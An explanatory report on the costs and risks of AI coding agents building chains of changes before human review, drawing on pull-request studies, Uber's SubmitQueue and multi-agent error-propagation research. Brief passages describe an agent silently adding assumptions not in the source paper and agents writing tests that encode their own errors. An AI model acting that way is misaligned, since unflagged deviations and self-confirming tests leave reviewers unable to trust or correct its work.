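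The result supports the basic idea of the timeline model, but the conditions were much easier than in human review. Checks took seconds or minutes rather than hours, and the verifier supplied the corrected output. A human reviewer usually returns comments, so the agent has to write the correction and wait for another verdict. The models were also small. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters did the work, and models with seven to 70 billion parameters checked it. Today's much stronger agents should need fewer corrections, but stronger verifiers may also find more to correct, so it's hard to say how the match rate would change.

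### The value of starting one step early

Sherlock limits the expected waste but doesn't compare it with the value of the time saved. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a rule that does:

EV = P × (value of the time saved) − (1 − P) × (cost of the step)

EV is the expected value of starting a step early, and P is the probability that its result will be usable. The cost counts only if the result is unusable, because a usable result would have cost the same to produce later.

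In Fareed's example, one agent lists the topics in a document and another researches a topic from the list. The research step costs 1.65 cents in model fees. Starting it early saves five seconds, which the operator values at one cent each. Three of the four previous early starts worked. Fareed combines this record with a prior estimate of 70%, weighted as two observations, to get a success probability of (1.4 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 0.733. The expected value of starting early is 0.733 × 5 − 0.267 × 1.65, or about 3.2 cents, so the step should start early.

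If P were only 40%, the expected value would fall to about one cent but remain positive. Fareed lets the operator require a safety margin between zero and the full cost of the step. In this example, starting early is worthwhile when P is above about 25% with no margin, or about 50% with the full margin. The system recalculates the value just before the step begins, so a run of recent failures can reverse the original decision.

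Fareed's rule, like *Speculative Actions*, was designed for agents that guess an output before it exists. An agent working ahead of review already has the output but doesn't know whether a reviewer will accept it. The same arithmetic applies if P is the chance of approval. Suppose working ahead delivers the next change eight hours sooner, the team values each hour at $2, and the agent spends $5 writing the change. With a 65% chance of approval, the expected value of working ahead is 0.65 × 16 − 0.35 × 5 = $8.65.

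This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. Someone may already have read the later change by the time a colleague rejects the earlier one. If reading it took half an hour at $100 an hour, a failure costs $55 instead of $5, and the expected value falls to −$8.85. These prices are invented, but a person's time can easily cost more than the agent's.

Little evidence supports the rule so far. Fareed tested it only on synthetic data generated from its own equations, which can confirm that the formulas are consistent but not that the rule saves time in practice. The calculation also assumes spare computing capacity, so it leaves out the delay that starting steps early can cause to other work when capacity is limited. The rule applies only to steps whose effects can be undone or held back.

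### Uber's SubmitQueue

Uber has used a similar approach in daily work since 2018, though with tests in place of reviewers. Its engineers share a few very large collections of code, and a change that works alone can fail when combined with another. Once a colleague approves a change, a system called SubmitQueue builds and tests the program with that change before merging it. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a day's thousand changes were tested one at a time, at 30 minutes each, the last would wait more than 20 days.

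SubmitQueue starts testing later changes before the earlier ones have finished. While it tests change A, it can test change B on top of A. That second result is valid only if A passes. If A fails, SubmitQueue needs a test of B without A, which it may already have started. The number of possible builds soon grows too large to run them all. Three conflicting changes have seven possible builds, and n changes have 2ⁿ − 1, although only n of them will be needed. SubmitQueue therefore uses past results to predict which changes will pass and runs the builds it is most likely to need. Changes that affect separate parts of the code can be merged independently.

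Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed real changes to Uber's iPhone apps at different speeds and compared several policies with an ideal system that knows every result in advance. The table shows how many times longer changes took under each policy than under the ideal system when 500 changes arrived per hour. The figures for the last three policies are for 500 machines.

| Policy | Median | 95th percentile |
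|---|---|---|
| Test conflicting changes one at a time | 80 | 129 |
| Test every possible combination | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Assume that every earlier change will pass | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Predict which changes will pass (SubmitQueue) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

An agent that works ahead on a single chain assumes that every earlier change will pass. In Uber's replay, a system that made this assumption was about nine times as fast as one that tested changes one at a time, but took about seven times as long as one that predicted which changes would pass. Adding machines didn't help, because one failure invalidated all the builds that relied on the failed change. A faster agent has the same problem if early changes in its chain keep failing.

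Prediction didn't prevent waste either. The original SubmitQueue stopped a running build whenever a new change created a more promising one. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it cut short 40% to 65% of builds this way and often had to schedule replacements. Many of these builds stopped because priorities had changed, so the figure isn't a failure rate.

Small changes also got stuck behind large ones, sometimes for as long as two hours. Uber's engineers let SubmitQueue merge or reject a small change without waiting for the large one, provided the small change gives the same result with and without it. Uber introduced this for its Go code in late May 2023, and the 95th-percentile wait in June was 74% shorter than in April. But SubmitQueue has to test every combination for the small change first.

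Juloori and colleagues describe a more selective redesign. It predicts how long each build will take and runs the extra combinations only if the small change is likely to finish first. It also skips builds that are unlikely to be needed. After Uber introduced it in July 2024, builds per change fell by about 53% and processor time fell by 44%. Engineers' 95th-percentile wait fell by 37% on average, for example from 34 to 19 minutes for the Go code. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, but all three code collections improved.

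A chain of agent-written changes is harder to speed up in this way. Engineers at Uber write their changes before SubmitQueue tests them, so a wrong prediction only means running tests again. When an agent writes each change on top of the last, a wrong prediction can also mean rewriting and rereading the later changes.

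## How much work is lost when an early change is rejected?

In the timeline model, for a given review delay, working ahead saves the same number of hours however often reviewers reject the agent's changes. But each rejection also wastes the work the agent has since built on the rejected change, and this waste rises steeply as reviewers reject more changes.

### Discarded changes in the ten-change example

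In the same chain as before, the agent writes ten changes, each takes an hour, and the review delay is eight hours. The verdict on change 1 arrives eight hours after the agent submits it, and by then the agent has also written changes 2 to 9. If the reviewer rejects change 1, the agent discards all eight. Rejecting change 2 also discards eight later changes, rejecting change 3 discards seven, and rejecting change 10 discards none. In general, the number of later changes discarded when change k is rejected is the smaller of 8 and 10 − k.

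Over the ten positions, these losses add up to 8 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 44. Each change fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it passes, where p is the chance of approval. The expected number of discarded changes is therefore:

44 × (1 − p)/p

This comes to about 4.9 changes if reviewers approve 90% of attempts and about 29 if they approve 60%. The agent also has to rewrite the rejected changes.

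| Chance of approval | Changes rejected | Later changes discarded | Changes written to deliver ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 4.9 | 16 |
| 65% | 5.4 | 23.7 | 39 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 29.3 | 46 |
| 50% | 10 | 44 | 64 |
| 33% | 20 | 89 | 120 |

An agent that waits for each change to be reviewed before starting the next loses no later work when a change is rejected. It writes about 11 changes to get ten approved when the approval rate is 90%, and about 17 when the rate is 60%.

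Most of the discarded work may be good. At a 90% approval rate, a reviewer would have accepted about 4.4 of the 4.9 discarded changes if the change they were built on had been sound. Less work is lost if the agent can reuse some of them, as it might with the clinic's booking page.

Shortening the review delay from eight hours to four reduces the expected loss at 90% approval from 4.9 changes to 3.3. Shortening the chain reduces the loss more. In a chain of two changes, only one later change is at risk, and the average loss is 0.11 changes.

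### A chain finished before the first review

Suppose instead that the agent writes all ten changes overnight and the reviewer starts at the bottom in the morning. A change survives this first pass only if the reviewer approves it and everything beneath it. For change k, the probability is p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of survivors:

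p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p)

At 90% approval, an average of 5.9 of the ten changes survive. Of the other 4.1, 0.65 are themselves rejected (about a third of chains have no rejection) and 3.5 are lost because they build on a rejected change. At 60% approval, only 1.5 changes survive on average.

Writing a longer chain hardly increases the number of changes that survive. As n grows, the average number that survive the first pass approaches p/(1 − p), which is nine at 90% approval and one and a half at 60%. At 60% approval, the average is about the same whether the agent submits ten changes or a hundred.

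### How often agents' pull requests fail

In three published studies, the failure rate for agents' pull requests ranges from 16.2% to 46.4%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests from five agents, of which 4,274 (38.7%) were not merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes, and projects rejected 1,497 of those 3,225 (46.4%). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that mostly the same developers wrote without it. Projects rejected 16.2% of the first group and 9.0% of the second.

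Much of the spread comes from which agents each study included. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent's rejection rate in projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity). These projects rejected 14.2% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 25.4% from Cursor, 28.7% from Claude Code, 44.5% from Devin and 45.0% from GitHub's Copilot, compared with 17.4% from people. Abujadallah and colleagues left Codex out because they couldn't tell what it had contributed to each fix, which probably explains part of their high rate.

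The rejection rate also depends on which projects are sampled. Claude Code's rate is 16% in Watanabe and colleagues' sample, which includes projects with as few as ten stars, and 29% in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. It is 39% in Peralta and colleagues' sample, which is limited to pull requests with a human comment in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers of popular projects may be more selective.

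Who submits the work also matters. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. That developer may have already looked at the code and often has the right to merge it. An agent that builds a long chain of changes overnight without supervision may have more in common with Devin than with Codex, though none of these studies tested that.

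All of these pull requests date from before August 2025, when most coding agents were new and much weaker than today's. Even then, the rates didn't rise steadily. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that merge rates fell for three of the five agents from the first quarter it examined to the second.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company until April 2026. By then, about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-authored, and these merged at the same rate as the others. This suggests that agents have caught up, although the company had also handed much of its reviewing to software, so its merge rates before and after that change are not fully comparable. In LinearB's 2026 figures, by contrast, only a third of AI pull requests merged within 30 days. A team that wants to use the formulas above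 should therefore measure its own approval rate.

### Closures that aren't verdicts on quality

A pull request that doesn't merge normally ends up "closed", a status that covers several outcomes, including rejection by the project and abandonment by the author. Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) studied abandoned pull requests in *On Wasted Contributions*, before coding agents existed. Because GitHub doesn't separate these from rejected ones, they had to search the discussions for words such as "stale" and "no response", and found 4,450 probable cases among 265,325 pull requests. Some contributors had struggled with reviewers' comments or failing tests, and others had never received a review.

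Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found clear signs of a technical failure in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already solved the problem or the pull request being only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

Abujadallah and colleagues read 306 rejected bug fixes and found that the most common identifiable reason for rejection was inactivity, at 17.3%. Only 5.6% were closed because the fix was wrong or incomplete, and 6.9% because automatic tests or builds failed. About half had no clear reason. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections, partly because Devin closes its own pull requests when nobody responds for a week. One developer opened a pull request only to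 see how Copilot would handle the task.

A project may close a pull request before anyone looks at it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) gives the example of the Ghostty terminal project, which automatically closes pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for. It also describes developers who review an agent's work inside their conversation with the agent. Rejections at that stage don't appear in pull request data, so counting closed pull requests can underestimate rejections as well as overestimate them.

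The reason a change is closed matters less for the chain built on it than for judging an agent. If the clinic closes the appointments table, the interface and the page are stuck whatever the reason. They are easier to rescue if a colleague has built a better table, because that table may do the same job. If the clinic closes the table because the clinic shouldn't store appointments at all, there is nothing to move them to.

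Projects rejected 36.9% of the 9,799 pull requests with human comments in Peralta and colleagues' data. By the formula, a ten-change chain would lose about 26 changes if every one of those rejections made the agent lose its later work, but about seven if only the clear technical failures did.

### When the reviewer asks for a small revision

Reviewers often ask for a correction instead of rejecting a change. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 46% of the Claude Code pull requests merged as first submitted, 38% merged after further edits, and 16% didn't merge. If every revision counts as a rejection, the approval rate is 46% and the ten-change chain has an expected loss of about 52 later changes. If the agent can keep its later work after a revision, only the 16% that didn't merge count as rejections, and the expected loss falls to about 8.5 changes.

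The true figure probably lies between the two, because it depends on what the revision changes. Of the revised pull requests, 23% had corrections to style, such as naming and formatting, which rarely affect the code above, and 48% had bug fixes. Some bug fixes leave the code above intact, but others, such as adding time zones to the clinic's appointments, change what that code has to do. The sample also counts any later edit as a revision, including edits that no reviewer requested.

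Working ahead can also save more time than the model predicts when changes need revision. A corrected change needs a second verdict, so an agent that waits loses another eight hours each time. An agent that works ahead can keep writing and wait for several such verdicts at once, but it still has to move the later changes onto the corrected version and check them. If 45% of changes need a revision before they merge, as in Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the agent would have to move and check individual later changes about 20 times in the ten-change chain.

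### When the faults share a cause

The calculations so far treat verdicts as independent, but one misunderstanding can make every change in a chain wrong. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of understanding the task correctly, and all ten changes are good if it does and bad if it doesn't. Each change still has a 90% chance of approval, but an average of nine changes survive the first pass instead of 5.9. The average number of later changes lost to a rejection falls from 3.5 to 0.9, and those were faulty anyway.

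When rejections share a cause, the average loss is smaller but falls on fewer chains. One chain in ten loses all its work, and the rest lose none. The review of the first change also becomes much more informative, because its result determines whether the other nine changes in that chain are accepted.

That benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the misunderstanding and explaining it. If the reviewer closes the first change without explaining why, the agent may write the next chain on the same wrong assumption and lose all ten changes again. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 64% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests, and Nakashima and colleagues found none for 68% of the rejected pull requests they read, which included some written by people. Reviewers may have explained some of these rejections elsewhere, for example in a chat.

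Verdicts also depend on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* estimated that differences between projects account for 27% of the variation in agent pull requests' underlying tendency to be rejected, compared with 13% for people's pull requests in the same projects. An average approval rate can therefore mislead. If half of an agent's chains go to projects that approve every change and half to projects that approve 80%, the average is still 90%, but the expected loss per chain rises from 4.9 changes to 5.5. All of that loss occurs in the stricter projects, which discard an average of 11 changes per chain.

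### When reviewers are the bottleneck

Discarded code may take little effort to write, but someone may have already read it, and the extra reading can lengthen the review delay and cancel out the time saved.

The amount of wasted review depends on whether people review the changes in order or at the same time. If one reviewer starts at the bottom of the chain and stops at the first rejection, working ahead adds no reviews. At 90% approval, the ten-change chain takes about 11 reviews, the same as if the agent had waited. If different people review the layers at the same time and read every change the agent writes, the chain takes 16 reviews. At 60% approval, it takes 17 reviews in order and 46 when the layers are reviewed at the same time.

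A moderate increase in reading can cause a large increase in waiting. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, work arrives at random and the average time from submission to verdict is:

reading time/(1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

Suppose a review takes an hour on average and the reviewer is busy 60% of the time, so a verdict takes 2.5 hours, including the wait. If the number of reviews per chain grows from 11 to 16, the reviewer is busy 86% of the time and a verdict takes more than seven hours. If it grows from 17 to 46, the reviewer would have to work 166% of the time, so the queue keeps growing. Everyone who needs that reviewer waits longer, including colleagues who never build on unreviewed results.

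The longer delay in turn increases the losses, because the agent writes more before it learns of a rejection. The ten-change chain is too short to show this, since an eight-hour delay already puts almost all of it at risk. But in a chain of 30 changes with 90% approval, lengthening the delay from eight to 20 hours raises the expected number of discarded changes from 23 to 43. A long enough delay also makes working ahead slower than waiting. In the ten-change example, that happens at about 17 hours if reviewers approve 60% of attempts.

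Reviewers seem to be scarce in many places. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes organisations in which the number of pull requests has outgrown reviewers' capacity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Even so, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers caused the delay. The study doesn't separate chains from single pull requests, so it can't show how much of the load came from work that someone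 later discarded.

Rejected work takes up reviewers' attention. In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, rejected bug fixes had a median of one to 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with two for merged fixes. When the agent had got the fix wrong or misunderstood the task, the median rejected fix had 103 changed lines to review.

### Relation chains on Gerrit

The largest study of chains under review, *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026), concerns people's work rather than agents'. It covers 401,256 changes and 29,580 chains from 15 projects that use Gerrit, a review website that has supported chains for years under the name "relation chains". The projects belong to three groups: OpenStack, which makes software for running data centres; Wikimedia, which makes the software behind Wikipedia;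 and ONAP, which automates telephone and data networks.

In 14 of the 15 projects, between 5% and 49% of changes belonged to a chain, with a median of 17%. These figures exclude one Wikimedia project in which software generated a single chain of almost 60,000 changes. Chains became more common in ten of the 15 projects and less common in four, all in ONAP. The paper's abstract reports increases in 14 projects, but its table of trends doesn't support that. Most chains are short, with a median length of two changes in 12 of the 15 projects, although one ONAP project had a chain of 98.

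Changes in chains took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as solo changes of similar size. More precisely, the figure measures the time until a change merged or its author abandoned it. It varies so much between projects that it makes a poor rule of thumb, as these median times show:

| Project group | Lines changed | In a chain (hours) | Solo (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStack | 30–99 | 324 | 180 |
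| Wikimedia | 9 or fewer | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wikimedia | 100–999 | 66 | 4.4 |
| ONAP | 30–99 | 25.1 | 24.9 |

In ONAP, being in a chain made almost no difference to how long small and medium-sized changes took, and Wikimedia's smallest changes were faster in chains. The study is also observational. Developers may split their hardest tasks into chains, and those tasks would take longer to review whether or not they were split.

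If chaining did multiply the delay by 2.6, from eight hours to about 21, working ahead in the ten-change example would still be faster than waiting at 90% approval. At 60% approval, it would take 176 hours, compared with 150 for waiting. Agents whose changes are often rejected would therefore be better off waiting, even without counting the discarded code.

Chained changes also went through more testing in some projects. In OpenStack, which tests every new version of every change, the median chained change received between 10 and 14 automatic test reports, depending on its position, compared with fewer than two for solo changes. ONAP, which tests less strictly, showed little difference. Changes in the middle of a chain usually took the longest. In OpenStack their median was 362 hours, compared with 270 for the base change and 324 for the top one. A middle change has to wait for the changes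 below it and may need updating whenever one of them is revised.

About a third of chained changes (33.5%) moved to a different place in the dependency structure during review, most often by detaching from a change that was still under review. The share was 25% in OpenStack and 50% in ONAP. This shows that developers don't always abandon work when there is a problem with a change beneath it. A reviewer of one ONAP change pointed out that it couldn't merge because its author had abandoned the change below it, and asked for it to be rebased onto the main branch. But the study doesn't report how many changes were saved this way or how much rewriting they took, so we can't tell how far the model overstates the loss.

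Belhouchette and colleagues also found that when a base change is difficult, the changes built on it tend to be difficult too. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is zero if two quantities are unrelated and one if they always rise together. The typical correlation between the base change and the average of its downstream changes was 0.61 for review time, 0.60 for the number of discussion messages and 0.43 for the number of revisions.

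Two of these figures partly result from how chains work. Later changes can't merge before the base does, so a slow base delays them too, and each correction to the base can force a new version of everything above it. The correlation for discussion is better evidence that problems cluster within chains, since a rebase doesn't require anyone to write a comment. But more discussion doesn't necessarily mean the code was wrong, because a reviewer who has argued at length about the base may simply read the later changes more closely.

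## What happens when an early error goes unnoticed?

If a reviewer approves a faulty change, or the tests pass while the change still waits for review, the agent keeps building on it and nothing marks the later work as suspect. When a reviewer rejects a change, the agent stops, and the team knows which later changes are affected.

### How an error spreads

Sometimes an agent carries a wrong value into later steps. If it plans a clinic's schedule using the wrong appointment length, it will miscalculate the number of patients per morning, and then the number for five mornings. Both calculations are correct given their inputs, so checking them separately doesn't reveal the original error. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might question an odd number, while an agent typically accepts it.

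A wrong assumption can also shape the design of later work. If the clinic's table stores times without a time zone, the agent may build an interface that doesn't ask patients which site they mean, and reminder emails that don't mention the site. Neither contains a wrong number that someone could search for. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which traced false claims through groups of agents, therefore counted an agent as having adopted a claim if its conclusion depended on the claim, even if the agent never stated it.

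The agent may also write tests that contain the same error. A test that books an appointment for ten o'clock and then checks for ten o'clock passes at both of the clinic's sites. If a colleague later adds time zones, the test may fail, which makes the correction look like the mistake. It's unclear how often agents write tests like this.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which a checking agent accepts incomplete evidence. They ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks and damaged some of the messages between them, for example by removing part of a message but leaving the rest readable. Their baseline was undamaged runs through the same software. Of the 15,882 runs in which the damage took effect, 80.2% failed. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning, rising to 76.2% when part of a message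 was missing. Since the experimenters caused the damage, these figures don't measure how often agents fail silently in ordinary use.

### Sherlock's fault injection

Ro and colleagues tested which steps most need checking in workflows that a model had planned for instruction-following, mathematics and programming tasks. They ran each workflow normally, ran it again with a fault in one step, and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer changed. They turned off random variation in the models' answers so that it wouldn't affect the comparison. The experiment covered more than 100 workflow graphs, which map how steps feed into one another, and more than 15,000 recorded runs.

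They used three kinds of fault, in proportions based on Cemri and colleagues' earlier analysis of multi-agent failures. Execution faults (52.7%) replaced a step's output with something wrong or inconsistent. Behavioural deviations (28.6%) changed the step's instructions, as if the agent had misread its task. Context losses (18.7%) removed some or all of the information from earlier steps.

Faults in final steps did the most harm, followed by faults in first steps. Faults in middle steps did the least because later steps could often correct them. First steps were an exception, since misreading the task there could affect everything that followed. Steps that combined many inputs, as the clinic's page would if it drew on free times, doctors' rotas and patient records, were more vulnerable than steps with few. The number of steps that used a step's output made little or no difference.

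These experiments isolate cause and effect well because they run the same workflow with and without the fault. They are less informative about work that lasts for days, since the workflows were short, the models were small, and nobody entered new data between steps. The score also depends only on the final answer, so a mistake in the middle doesn't lower it if that answer is right. In a software project, the middle layers are part of the product. A faulty interface stays in use even if the page built on it hides the fault, and the next program that uses the interface may not hide it. The result about the number of dependent steps is also less reassuring for such projects, which may have many outputs that people use.

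### Do errors grow or shrink from agent to agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked their work. The study tested a single agent and four ways of organising several agents across nine models and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

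The factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra computing work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, the single agent solved 46.6% of tasks and the independent agents 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%. With a coordinator, the success rate was 46.3%, almost the same as for one agent. In the study's regression, the error amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success. The 17.2 also doesn't measure what happens in a chain, because the independent agents never read each other's work and a last step joined their answers together.

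Kim and colleagues found that when a coordinator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average compared with a single agent. Without such checks, they rose by 4.6%.

An error in a base change can reach everything built on it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They gave groups of agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, using six ways of organising the group and three Qwen models, and compared normal runs with runs that contained a planted factual error. When the error was in material that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in one agent's input, accuracy fell by about two to four points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in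 shared material.

To measure how an error spreads, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim and counted the agents that ended up repeating it or relying on it. The share was 100% when all messages passed through a central agent, 98% when agents communicated freely, 92% when they worked in layers, and 82% when agents in the same layer could also communicate with one another. In the model the researchers fitted to these results, an agent that had adopted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping it in each round.

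Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found instead that later models tended to reduce earlier errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer between zero and one for false or unsupported claims. In the three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Across all handovers, the next model corrected 35.2% of the claims they tracked and weakened another 19.4%, while 21.3% remained just as false and 7.3% got worse. But the later models also removed or spoiled some true statements, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

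The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Each model's average score matches the scores by position so exactly that GPT-5.3 must always have gone first in these chains and Llama 3 last, so part of the drop could come from the change of model. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first. This suggests that seeing earlier answers reduced its errors by about a fifth, whereas the main result suggests more than a third.

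The two studies also gave later agents different jobs. Jamshidi and colleagues had each model answer the same question again with the earlier answers in view, which is a kind of review. An agent working ahead has moved on to a different task, such as writing the clinic's interface, and has little reason to reconsider the table. Xie and Yu's results are probably a better guide to that situation, although both studies used planted errors and much shorter tasks.

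Recovery also depends on whether later agents can get information that didn't pass through the faulty step. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced accuracy by 23.7 points in linear groups, 10.5 in flat groups and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. The hierarchical groups did best because a supervising agent saw several answers to the same subtask. Zhou and colleagues found no such advantage for hierarchical groups. When messages were damaged, their flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential groups completed 3.3% and hierarchical groups 3.2%. The flat groups usually succeeded because the evidence could reach later agents by another path.

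A better model may not replace that second path. When Zhou and colleagues reran failed tasks with a flat group, 19.3% to 27.0% succeeded, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% when they switched to another model. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models correct each other less because their explanations are more persuasive.

### Does reliability fall as pⁿ?

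A common argument against long chains is that small error rates compound. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, and the result is correct only if every step is, the chance of a correct result is pⁿ. (In the earlier formulas, p was the chance of approval.) At 95% accuracy per step, a ten-step chain gives a correct result about 60% of the time, and a hundred-step chain about 0.6% of the time.

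*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete if each step has the same chance of being correct, whatever happened before it, and no errors are corrected. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. A small improvement per step therefore allows much longer tasks.

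Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth step, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell partly because the history contained the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong answers into the history, the models made more new mistakes. pⁿ was therefore too high an estimate for models without a separate reasoning stage.

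Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. This is encouraging because today's agents generally use reasoning models. However, Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the total, even if the total was already wrong. Reasoning prevented old errors from causing new ones, but an old error could remain in the total. Similarly, the clinic's schedule would be wrong if an agent did flawless arithmetic with the wrong appointment length.

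Checks change the calculation. If checks catch a share d of the errors, and the agent fixes those before they affect later steps, the chance that a step ends up correct rises from p to:

p + (1 − p)d

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The table shows the chance that the whole chain is correct.

| Steps | No errors fixed | 80% of errors fixed | 99% of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
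| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 61% |

The formula still treats errors as independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands the task in 5% of chains and writes tests that share the misunderstanding. At most 95% of chains can then be correct, however many other errors the tests catch. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats the idea that errors compound independently as a useful starting point rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

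The strongest counterexample to a simple pⁿ is a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's Claude produced in 11 days in August 2026. The proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. But the proof is written in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any proof with a gap. Lean lets a mathematician work ahead by putting a placeholder where a proof is missing and building on the theorem anyway, but it flags every placeholder. The finished proof contains none, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Earlier attempts had failed for a different reason: agents lost track of what they had done and repeated each other's work.

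Few projects have a verifier that strong. Even a proof checker can't tell whether a definition means what its author intended.

### The cost of finding out late

*Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, describes a researcher using an agent to turn a paper into a machine-checked proof. The paper was about what happens when a computer rounds a number twice. The researcher noticed that the agent had added assumptions that weren't in the paper, and asked whether it could remove them. The agent tried to derive them from the original assumptions, got stuck, went back to the last stable version and eventually gave up. When asked to prove something else instead, it returned a counterexample.

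The logic of the counterexample was correct, but a definition at the start didn't fully specify one method of rounding, and the agent had guessed wrong about some unusual cases. If someone had asked about those cases at the beginning, a small addition to the definition would have resolved them. Instead, the agent worked on proofs that couldn't succeed, and the researcher had to work backwards from the counterexample to find out why. This was a small case, and the researcher was watching closely enough to interrupt.

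In a larger project, an early error takes more work to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. At the pace of the earlier example, one change an hour with an eight-hour review delay, at most eight later changes could be affected if the reviewer rejects the first. None of them has merged, and the stack shows which ones they are. If the reviewer instead approves the first change, the agent keeps working without a break, and someone finds the fault five days after the change was submitted, up to 120 later changes may depend on it. At half an hour each, checking them would take a person 60 hours, compared with four hours for the original eight. Stored data may need correcting too, as in the time-zone example. Even if only ten of the 120 changes are affected, someone may have to read all of them to find those ten.

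## Why is dependent work hard to separate and repair?

Once a reviewer finds a fault, someone has to remove or correct the faulty change without damaging the work around it. Git, the version control system that GitHub uses, can reverse the lines of an old change or replay the later changes without it. Developers on Gerrit often detach changes from a chain during review. But Git tracks only lines of text and the order of changes, and later work can depend on the faulty change in other ways. The clinic's appointments table could give rise to four kinds of dependency:

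| What the later work depends on | Example | What version control records |
|---|---|---|
| The same lines | The table and the interface both edit one settings file | The overlapping lines |
| Behaviour | The page expects the interface to return local times | Only the order of the changes |
| An assumption in an agent's context or notes | An agent noted that appointments last 15 minutes and used this in a staffing plan | Nothing |
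| An effect outside the system | Patients have received reminders with times from the table | Nothing |

### Lines and behaviour

Git can stop a rebase or the reversal of a change when edits touch the same lines, but this check flags some compatible edits and misses some incompatible ones. *MergirafSemi* (2026) gives the example of two developers who add unrelated functions at the same place in a file. A line-based tool reports a conflict, although the additions are compatible. If two edits affect the same part of the program on different lines, the tool combines them without a warning.

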